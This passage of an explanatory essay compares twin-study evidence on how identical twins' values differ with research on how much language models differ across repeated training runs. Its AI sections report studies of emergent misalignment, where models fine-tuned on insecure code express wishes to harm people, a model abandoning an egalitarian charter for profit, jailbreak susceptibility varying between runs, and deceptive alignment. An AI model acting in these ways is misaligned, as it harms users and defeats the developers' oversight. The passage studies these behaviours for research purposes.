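The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people everywhere recognize but rank differently. They include benevolence (caring for the people close to you) and power (status and control over others). Schwartz's questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as one who thinks it is important to be in charge, and asks how similar the respondent is to each.

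Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave a shortened version covering eight of the values to German twins aged 7 to 11, including 138 identical pairs. Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, gave the full version to Australian twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 identical pairs. The table shows the identical-twin correlations, adjusted for age and sex, and the unshared part of the variance after correction for measurement error. Kandler and colleagues made this correction themselves, while for the adults it comes from dividing each correlation by the scale's reliability.

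| Value | Children, r_MZ | Children, unshared after correction | Adults, r_MZ | Adults, unshared after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 41% | 0.33 | 55% |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 48% | 0.44 | 37% |
| Security | 0.19 | 77% | 0.32 | 48% |
| Power | 0.40 | 41% | 0.25 | 62% |
| Achievement | 0.47 | 38% | 0.10 | 88% |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 67% | 0.23 | 70% |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 54% | 0.20 | 71% |
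| Self-direction | 0.37 | 31% | 0.29 | 57% |
| Universalism | – | – | 0.35 | 56% |
| Tradition | – | – | 0.52 | about 0% |

Correction lowers the unshared part from an average of 65% to 50% in the children and from 70% to 54% in the adults. About half of the real variation in these values therefore lies between people with the same genes who grew up in the same home.

The figures for single values are much less certain. With about 135 pairs, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.45, so sampling error could explain most of the differences between the two studies. It probably doesn't explain the difference for achievement, where the correlations are 0.47 and 0.10, but the two samples also differed in age and country.

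The result for tradition can't be right, because the correlation between twins (0.52) is slightly higher than the scale's estimated reliability (0.51), which would make the corrected correlation greater than 1. The reliability is probably an underestimate, as can happen when a short scale asks about different things. If other reliabilities are also too low, the correction has attributed too much of the difference between twins to measurement error, and the twins differ more than the table suggests.

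Other twin studies have also found that genes influence values. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all published twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most values, and that the shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes. Kandler and colleagues also tested the children's parents. Parents and children had somewhat similar values, but mainly because they shared genes. What parents passed on through upbringing explained only about 1% of the variation in the children's values.

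Measurement error has been a bigger problem in research on moral foundations, which are basic moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. When Kevin Smith and colleagues reported that these were neither heritable nor stable in Australian twins, Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, objected that their first questionnaire was too short and poor to measure anything. The objection is serious because, if a test has a reliability of 0.2, even twins with identical morals will correlate at only about 0.2, and researchers who ignore the error will attribute about 80% of the variance to the nonshared environment.

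Results for utilitarian views are clearer. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports an analysis of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins. Heritability was 58% for impartial concern for everyone's well-being and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Identical twins must be at least as similar as their genes make them, so nonshared factors can explain at most 42% of the variation in the first trait and 58% in the second.

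Twins can be much more alike in political attitudes. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, analyzed 583 complete identical pairs with average ages of about 15, 21 and 27. After correcting for error, they found that the unshared part of the variation was 14% for right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for order and established conventions) and 37% for social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Earlier work that also used ratings by people who knew the twins found similar results, with corrected correlations of 0.88 for authoritarianism and 0.66 for social dominance orientation.

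The 2025 study measured each attitude with four questions, and the correction kept only what the four answers had in common. If one twin sincerely agrees with a statement about obedience and the other doesn't, but they answer the other three questions alike, most of that disagreement counts as error. Twins can therefore have nearly the same general outlook and still disagree about particular questions.

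The oldest twins were the most alike in authoritarianism. If chance differences simply accumulated, as they may have done in the mice that roamed a shared enclosure, one would expect the oldest twins to be the least alike. However, the three age groups consisted of different people, so this isn't direct evidence that twins grow more alike with age. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) found that unshared influences helped explain changes over time in economic views but not in social ones.

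### The search for experiences that make twins differ

In 1987, Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. Their article appeared with 32 commentaries. None of the commentators disputed that the children differ, but they disagreed widely about the reasons. Plomin and Daniels proposed looking first for systematic causes, such as birth order, unequal treatment by parents, relations between siblings, and different friends and teachers.

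To show that unequal treatment matters, researchers have to establish that parents treat their children differently and that the children's behavior differs accordingly. They also have to rule out genetic differences, because parents may be stricter with a child who was difficult to begin with. If the identical twin whom the parents treat more harshly tends to be more anxious, genetic differences can't explain it, although that twin's anxiety may still have provoked the harshness.

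According to Plomin, reviews including one by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron in 2000 found that measured differences in experience explained only about 1 to 2% of the variance. A ten-year study of 700 families came to the same conclusion. Larger effects usually appeared when the same parent had described both the parenting and the child, and disappeared when different people described each.

Gidziela and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the influence of non-shared environment*, followed about 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Together, the differences in surroundings that parents reported over those years predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variance in the behavior problems that the twins reported at age 21.

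Poor measurement explains part of this failure. If an experience really accounts for 4% of the variance in behavior, but the measure of the experience has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of behavior 0.8, the experience will seem to account for only 1.6% (4% × 0.5 × 0.8). But errors of that size can't make a cause that accounts for a third or half of the variance seem to account for only 0.2%.

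A rare experience can have a large effect on the people it happens to and still explain little of the variance in a population. Plomin cites a meta-analysis in which childhood maltreatment accounted for about 2% of the variance in mental health problems. If one child in ten were maltreated, that 2% would correspond to an average difference of nearly half a standard deviation between those children and the rest. Rare events can't explain why most twins differ. When Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression, just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident.

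The remaining possibility is that there are many small systematic causes. In the example with r_MZ = 0.45, a hundred independent experiences could each explain 0.35% of the variance and together account for the whole 35%. Even with perfect measurement, a study would need about 1,200 pairs of identical twins to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a given one. The failure to find large causes is therefore good evidence that no single kind of experience explains most of the differences, but much weaker evidence that experience as a whole is unimportant.

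### The gloomy prospect

Plomin and Daniels had worried from the start that the important influences might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events", a possibility they called "the gloomy prospect". Turkheimer concluded in 2000 that the gloomy prospect was true. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* (2025) likewise describes three decades of searching as having "largely come up empty-handed".

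In a 2024 article, Plomin accepts that the nonshared environment may be "real but random", meaning unpredictable. Random influences can still have lasting effects, and doctors can treat a disorder without knowing what set it off. Plomin also suggests that the influences may come from noise in the body or from differences in how two people perceive the same situation ("nonshared experience"), rather than from events. *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* extends the argument to intelligence. The shared environment explains 20 to 30% of the variance in intelligence in childhood but almost none by early adulthood, and the paper proposes that random processes inside the person produce the nonshared part.

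Some researchers still look for systematic nonshared influences. *Nature vs Nurture*, a news report, describes a twin study that found small effects of parenting on traits such as conscientiousness. The researchers argue that their results count against the view that nonshared influences are random, but such small effects leave most of the variance unexplained.

Molenaar and colleagues had already argued, more specifically, that bifurcations in development create differences between individuals. *The presence of bifurcations as a 'third component of individual differences'* argues that Gärtner's animal results make this relevant to human twins too. Kevin Mitchell similarly argues that genes specify how a brain should develop, but the same instructions never produce exactly the same brain twice, so twins can have innate differences that are not genetic. Gerald Edelman predicted in 1987 that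 the brains of identical twins would differ in wiring in ways that affect how they function.

Plomin's claim is broader than Molenaar's or Mitchell's. If one twin happens to sit next to a future best friend on the first day of school, the consequences are random in Plomin's sense, but they aren't developmental noise. Researchers' long failure to find systematic causes supports the broader claim, but it doesn't show whether twins differ because of chance experiences or chance events in the brain.

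Plomin's evidence for noise in particular comes mainly from clones, including the mollies that swam at different speeds on their first day. But results from clones can't be used to estimate how much of the residual variation in people comes from noise, because laboratory animals live in unusually uniform conditions. Suppose noise contributes a variance of 10 in both mice and people, while private experiences contribute almost nothing in caged mice and 30 in human children. Noise would then account for nearly all of the residual variation in the mice but only a quarter in the people.

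### Mutations and the womb

Identical twins can differ genetically, so some of the unshared variance could be genetic. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* reports that twins differ by an average of 5.2 early mutations. According to *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome*, that study covered 381 pairs and two sets of triplets, and the number of differences ranged from none to more than 100. About 15% of the twins had a substantial number of mutations that their sibling lacked.

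Identical twins can differ genetically because the cells of the early embryo already carry different mutations before it splits. In some cases, all of one twin's cells descend from a single one of these cells, so any mutation it carried is present throughout that twin's body. *Embryonic origin of cancer in newborn twins* (2026) traced 20 early mutations through the tissues of one pair. Seven were found mainly in one twin, and some of those were present in nearly all of that twin's cells.

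Few of these mutations are likely to affect personality. Only one or two percent of the genome codes for proteins, so if five mutations fall at random, fewer than one pair in ten will differ in protein-coding DNA. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins* (2024) examined 30 healthy pairs and found that most of the differences were outside the coding regions. Mutations there can still affect how active a gene is.

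Cells also keep mutating after the split. In their review of individuality, Leao and colleagues report that each cell that gives rise to neurons has accumulated 200 to 400 mutations by the 20th week of pregnancy. Most later mutations affect only a small fraction of the brain, although the review links an excess of them in certain regions of DNA to autism. Plomin, unlike Vogt, treats all such mutations as a form of biological noise, but twin correlations include them in the unshared part either way.

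Conditions in the womb can also make twins differ. *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis* (2025) describes a long-standing theory that the timing of the split determines whether twins share a chorion, the outer membrane from which part of the placenta develops. Under this theory, each twin forms its own chorion if the embryo divides within about three days of fertilization, and the twins share one if it divides a few days later. Twins who share a placenta may get unequal shares of its blood supply, and one can be born much smaller than the other. This difference contributes to 1 − r_MZ, but it isn't developmental noise in the narrow sense because it begins outside the embryo.

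Plomin discounts the womb's influence because Gärtner's identical mice were no more alike when they developed in the same foster mother than in different ones. That experiment tested whether sharing a mother makes twins similar, but not whether two embryos in one womb receive the same blood supply, which is the more important question for human twins.

Twin studies also miss some of the noise that occurs before the embryo splits. A chance event in the egg or the undivided embryo can affect both twins alike, which raises their correlation. Measurements of asymmetry in flies similarly miss noise that lengthens both wings. The omission is probably small, because the split usually happens within two weeks of fertilization and most development comes afterward.

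### Why twins can't separate noise from experience

In the worked example, real differences between twins accounted for 0.35 of the variance. Developmental noise might supply 0.30 of this and private experience 0.05, or the other way around. Both combinations give r_MZ = 0.45, because the correlation depends only on their sum. Testing more twins would make the 0.35 more precise but would not help separate noise from experience. Adding fraternal twins, parents or other siblings doesn't help either, since they only provide information about what family members have in common.

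Leao and colleagues note that twins raised apart are strikingly similar to twins raised together, which suggests that a shared home has little effect. But twins raised apart differ in both their private experiences and their developmental noise, so comparing them does not show which of the two causes their remaining differences.

How long a difference between identical twins lasts doesn't reliably indicate its cause. A chance difference in brain wiring before birth could last for life, but so could the effects of an illness at age two. Noise can also produce new differences later in life, for example through chance changes in the chemical marks on DNA.

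Researchers can test whether brain differences between twins correlate with differences in behavior, but a correlation does not show which caused the other. If an accident of wiring makes one twin bolder and that twin chooses more adventurous friends, researchers studying friendships might attribute the boldness to the friends, while researchers scanning the twins' brains in adulthood might mistake the effects of the friendships for the original cause. In flies, Linneweber and colleagues could silence the neurons in question and see whether the link with behavior disappeared, but researchers cannot do this to a human twin.

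Measuring twins' brains soon after birth and following the twins for years would help, because friends and schools could not have caused a difference that was already there. But differences in the womb could have caused it, so even this would give only an upper limit on how much noise before birth contributes. For now, the upper limit is roughly half of the real variation for Schwartz's values and may be as low as a seventh for authoritarianism, and twin studies provide no lower limit.

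## How much AI models differ when only chance differs between training runs

Unlike a person's upbringing, an AI model's training can be repeated. A language model predicts text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the long first phase, a program adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behavior, including how it answers questions and what it refuses to do. A *training run* is one complete training of a model. If two runs use the same program, data and settings, any differences between the finished models come from chance.

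### What a seed fixes and what it doesn't

A training program gives the weights random starting values and shuffles the training examples. Some programs also switch off random parts of the network at each step. In reinforcement learning, the program generates answers by random sampling and rewards the good ones. A formula produces the random numbers for all these choices from one starting number, the *seed*, so two runs with the same seed start with the same weights and see the data in the same order.

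The seed doesn't control the order of the hardware's arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum into parts that may finish in a different order each time, and they round after each addition. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 if it added from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums.

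Researchers can force a fixed order, but they often don't. For example, *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports one run per configuration, all with seed 42, and warns that a new run on another system might not produce identical weights. Hardware also affects a model's output after training. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), an image-generation experiment, the same seed reproduced all 100 images exactly on the same GPU but produced different images on different GPUs.

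### Why a tiny early difference can grow

Rounding errors would hardly matter if training corrected them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, mostly with small image-recognition networks. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, changed one slightly, and then trained both with the same data order and no hardware noise. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce clearly different networks.

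To decide whether two networks were clearly different, the researchers measured the *barrier* between them:

barrier = the maximum, over α between 0 and 1, of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' weights, and L is the loss, a measure of error on the training data. The formula compares the loss of networks partway between these two with the loss of the two themselves. If both have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is at least 1.5. A barrier near zero means the two networks are close variants of one solution, and a high barrier means training led them to separate solutions.

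The same small changes had much less effect when the researchers made them after just 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights left any barrier. Each update depends on the current weights, so an early difference affects every later update, but the network soon settles into a region that small changes can't move it out of. The differences did not grow exponentially, unlike those in the chaotic equation that Molenaar and Raijmakers used for twins.

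Two networks can also look different just because they have the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried rearranging the neurons to match, but this didn't lower the barriers. That suggests the networks really work differently, although a better matching method might have succeeded.

*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specialized set of examples, is usually more stable because it starts from a trained network. But on some language tasks, a model with more pretraining was more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

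A barrier doesn't show how much a difference matters to a user. The copies reached similar accuracy, so they might have behaved almost identically in practice.

### One hundred copies that passed the same test

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

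On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On questions of this kind, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%.

Either strategy works on most ordinary sentences, so the training data did little to favor one over the other, and chance had a large influence on which one each copy learned. Even on the harder test, the copies varied this much in only one of the six main categories and were reasonably consistent in the other five.

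The copies that passed and those that failed also seem to have reached separate solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by the barriers between them. These groups were almost the same as those based on the harder test.

Differences in test scores between runs can overstate how much the models differ in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT for another task. Their error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21 points. Real differences in quality therefore accounted for only about 7% of the variance in test scores,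 and the rest came from how well each run happened to suit those particular questions. For the larger version of BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality.

### The same average with different answers

*Aggregate agreement* means that two models have the same average score. *Item-level agreement* means that they give the same response to each question. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may get the same 70 right or differ on as many as 60.

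McCoy's copies showed both kinds of agreement on the standard test. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 72%. But these copies shared all their pretraining, and models that are pretrained separately have much less in common.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 complete pretraining runs: ten seeds for each of five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (another word for weights). The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and so was the course of learning.

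Item-level agreement was only moderate. The researchers measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the two tests they highlighted, κ ended at about 0.5. If two models choose each of four possible answers equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. Some of the disagreement may come from guesses on questions that were too hard for such small models.

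Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one of four tests. That alone isn't strong evidence that something went wrong, because about 5 of the 200 scores would be that far out by chance if the scores followed bell curves. However, these were also the only two runs in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

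Failures can be much more common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight small pretraining runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. (Lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.) A developer could easily spot a failure this large from the loss alone and discard the run, but would find it harder to catch a model with normal loss and unusual values.

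Consistency can also depend on what a test measures. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared how well models trained from three random seeds learned grammar, across 3,264 combinations of grammatical pattern and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more. In PolyPythias, measures of gender bias varied widely between runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

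### Whether larger models become more alike

Comparing answers misses differences in how strongly a model favors each one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the probabilities that models from the same collection of runs gave to every possible next word. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

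KL = Σ p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to the word *w*. If one model gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and "rug" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23. Both models rank "mat" first, so a test that recorded only their top choice would find no difference. The divergence is zero only if all the probabilities match.

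The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 of 143,000 training steps, they hardly changed. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text. After that, they slowly became more alike again. Their predictions of real text improved throughout, even while the models were diverging.

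Larger models became alike again faster, whereas the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models converged well on common words and on function words such as "the", but ended up further apart on rare words than at the beginning.

Models that predicted the same training text perfectly would all give the same probabilities. Larger models come closer to this, which is a reason to expect their pretrained versions to express similar opinions in similar proportions. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured word prediction rather than values, in models of at most 410 million parameters. The models agreed least on rare and meaningful words, which may matter more for values than words like "the". Post-training also changes which answers a model gives, so similar pretrained models could still end up with different values. To test whether values converge with scale, researchers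 would have to train models of several sizes, each more than once, and compare their answers to questions about values.

### Political opinions after repeated post-training

Repeating only post-training is much cheaper, and researchers have done this for values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They trained three pretrained models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from 0 to 100% Democratic answers in steps of 10%. The agreement score was then

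agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

They repeated the training with three seeds, which changed the data order, the starting values of the weights added for fine-tuning, and any sampling of answers. They calculated the standard deviation across the three runs for each mixture, then combined the 11 standard deviations into a root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares).

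The standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. That is about one to eight questions in a set of 100, if every answer matches one party or the other. The mixture of opinions in the training data had a far larger effect, moving the agreement score from 0.00 to 0.99 in one of the models.

The most consistent method was generally direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. DPO after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave spreads of 0.023, 0.023 and 0.012 for the three models, compared with 0.042, 0.033 and 0.023 for ordinary fine-tuning alone. On one model, a longer sequence with reinforcement learning before DPO had a slightly lower spread (0.018), although Liu and colleagues describe DPO as having the lowest spread on all three.

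These figures probably understate how much opinions can vary. The models were trained on reworded versions of the same questions, so chance had relatively little effect on their answers. The agreement score is an aggregate, so two runs with the same score may agree with the Democrats on different questions. Finally, the three runs of each model began with the same pretrained weights.

### What a shared pretrained model hides

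The choice of pretrained model can affect a language model's cognitive biases more than the fine-tuning that follows. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 such biases, including judging a treatment more favorably when its description gives the survival rate instead of the death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models with three random seeds each, and swapped the fine-tuning data between the two. Changing the seed caused some variation in the biases, slightly more than in factual knowledge. But models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

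The two pretrained models differed in design and data, so this comparison doesn't show how much chance in pretraining contributes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that item-by-item refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from runs with different seeds. The correlation was only slightly higher than 0.811 between reruns of a single seed, so fixing the seed is a poor substitute for keeping the same pretrained model. Repeating only the post-training of one pretrained model can therefore make behavior look much more reproducible than it would be if developers repeated the whole process.

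Small differences in training data can change a model more than a different random seed does. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model extra training, between pretraining and post-training, on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. With 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples replaced by ones that favored profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

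That change was deliberate, so it doesn't measure the effect of chance. It shows that a trained motive can be fragile when most training examples fit two motives equally well, as most ordinary sentences fit two strategies in McCoy's experiment. The two versions of the model also endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Comparing models from repeated runs by their answers about their values could therefore miss a large difference in their behavior.

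### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original example, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people when asked about things other than code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how consistently this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and fine-tuned matching copies on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model rated the completions' alignment from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a run as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse than the secure-code version.

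Two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, three showed it with only one, and the other seven showed it with neither. The table gives the drop in score, with an asterisk where the drop was statistically significant.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
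| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Counting significant results makes the seeds look more inconsistent than they were. With the first seed, Llama's drop of 0.99 was not significant, but Qwen3-235B's nearly equal drop of 1.02 was. All ten changes were drops, though their size varied, and Llama's doubled from one seed to the other.

The second seed produced the larger drop in all five models. By chance alone, one seed or the other would do so about one time in 16, so the seed may have affected the models in a similar way, perhaps through the order of the examples.

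The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during its 40 steps of training. In Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose a stopping point based on the first run would have stopped the second too late.

Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so larger models may be more predictable in this respect without being safer. However, one of the two largest models showed it with only one seed.

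Other changes to training may make little difference once a model has learned the harmful task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No run was clearly better aligned than another unless it had learned the task less well. They varied the schedule rather than the seed, but the result suggests that different routes through training can lead to much the same behavior.

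### When a repeat changes the conclusion

Smaller effects on behavior are more vulnerable to chance. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to give short, plain answers and checked whether this affected social stereotyping. The test questions didn't contain enough information for an answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Across three runs, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Taken individually, only the first increase was clearly different from zero.

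Testing one trained model twice changed its result by only 0.013 points, so the differences between runs weren't just noise in the test. Biologists similarly calculate repeatability to separate lasting differences between animals from temporary ones. Treating the three runs as a sample of all possible runs gives an average increase of 0.82 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 1.73.

A comparison with other training data gives stronger evidence. Three models trained on the original long answers answered "unknown" more often than before (by 1.39, 1.60 and 1.60 points), while all three style-trained models answered "unknown" less often (by 1.34, 0.46 and 0.65 points).

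Han also tried short answers that kept expressions of doubt. The changes in the three runs were −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points. A researcher with only the second run would have concluded that this training makes a model more likely to answer, and one with only the third would have concluded the opposite.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, describe the same danger in a study of when an AI assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Models trained with two reward schemes scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.536 before this training. Repeated runs of a single scheme varied enough to account for these differences, so the researchers did not rank the schemes.

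### How little three runs reveal

Three runs are better than one, but they give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a model trained to reason in Greek. Two scored near 76% and the third 68.7%, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If scores from all possible runs follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

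s × √((n − 1)/χ²_high) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²_low)

Here *s* is the observed standard deviation and *n* is the number of runs. χ²_high and χ²_low are the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, these values are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the interval is 0.52 to 6.3 times *s*, or 2.3 to 27.7 points.

| Number of runs | Lower limit (multiple of estimate) | Upper limit (multiple of estimate) |
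|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

Testing each model on more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the same three models more precisely without adding any new ones. The figures from Liu and colleagues are somewhat more precise than an ordinary three-run estimate because they combine 11 mixtures. If all 11 were independent, the interval would run from about 0.77 to 1.4 times the estimate. But every mixture used the same three seeds, and in most of the methods the runs for one seed also shared their earlier stages, so the real uncertainty is larger.

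The formula also assumes that results follow a bell curve, which may be wrong. The Greek results look more like two normal runs and one partial failure than like ordinary scatter. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, at about the same length, but the share of responses without a properly marked final answer ranged from 3% to 41%.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect. If one run in ten produced a model with bad values, three runs would all look fine 73% of the time. When none of three runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper 95% confidence limit). That limit falls to 26% after ten runs without a failure, and to about 6% after 50. The three failures in eight pretraining runs are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%.

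None of these studies repeated the full training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and pretraining a large model 50 times would be extremely expensive. The largest repeated training that van der Wal and colleagues describe is by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each in 2024 and did not release them. Schreiber and Goldstein worked with far larger models but repeated only the fine-tuning. Any estimate of how much the values of frontier models would vary if developers repeated their pretraining therefore has to be extrapolated from much smaller models.

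## Whether developmental noise is a reason to expect inconsistent values across training runs

If flies with the same genes can differ for life in how straight they walk, perhaps models from the same training program can differ in how honest they are. Nobody has trained a frontier model repeatedly to find out, so it is tempting to fill the gap with biology. The argument would go like this:

1. Animals with the same genes and surroundings still develop lasting differences in behavior.
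2. Training a model is also a long process in which chance events shape later ones.
3. A model's values resemble the traits that vary widely among clones, such as behavior, more than they resemble the body plan, which hardly varies.
4. Differences that large would matter in a model.

Therefore, one well-behaved training run is weak evidence that the next will behave well.

It is well established that genetically identical organisms can differ in behavior even when raised in the same surroundings, although some of the differences come from mothers or from unnoticed features of the surroundings. In the comparison with AI, the training program corresponds to the genes and the training data to the surroundings. Random starting weights and rounding errors are like chance events inside an embryo. The order of the data is more like luck in finding food, which counts as developmental noise only under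 Vogt's wider definition. In one respect, repeated runs are better controlled than any animal experiment, because every run can receive exactly the same text, while even mice in the same cage have slightly different experiences.

Part of the conclusion doesn't depend on biology. One good training run is some evidence against frequent failures but almost none against rare ones. Suppose that either no runs go wrong or 2.3% do. A good first run is certain in the first case and 97.7% likely in the second, so it barely helps to tell them apart. If the alternative is that half of all runs go wrong, a good first run doubles the odds that none do. The biology adds to this only if it gives a reason to expect large differences between runs.

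### Whether early accidents last

Machine learning researchers discuss this question under the name *path dependence*. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, what a network happens to learn early affects what it learns later, so repeated runs can reach different solutions. If it is low, later training overwrites these early differences and every run reaches much the same solution.

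Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. The BERT copies that learned different strategies suggest high path dependence, and so does reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns a task and sometimes learns next to nothing. *Grokking*, in which a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on an exact method, suggests low path dependence. Other researchers found that ordinary training produces a particular network about as often as one would get it by picking weights at random and keeping only networks that perform well, which suggests that the route through training matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought both were possible.

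Grokking is weak evidence about whether values will be consistent across training runs. Networks that learn to add must give the same answers because each sum has only one right answer, but many ways of balancing honesty against kindness may fit the training data equally well.

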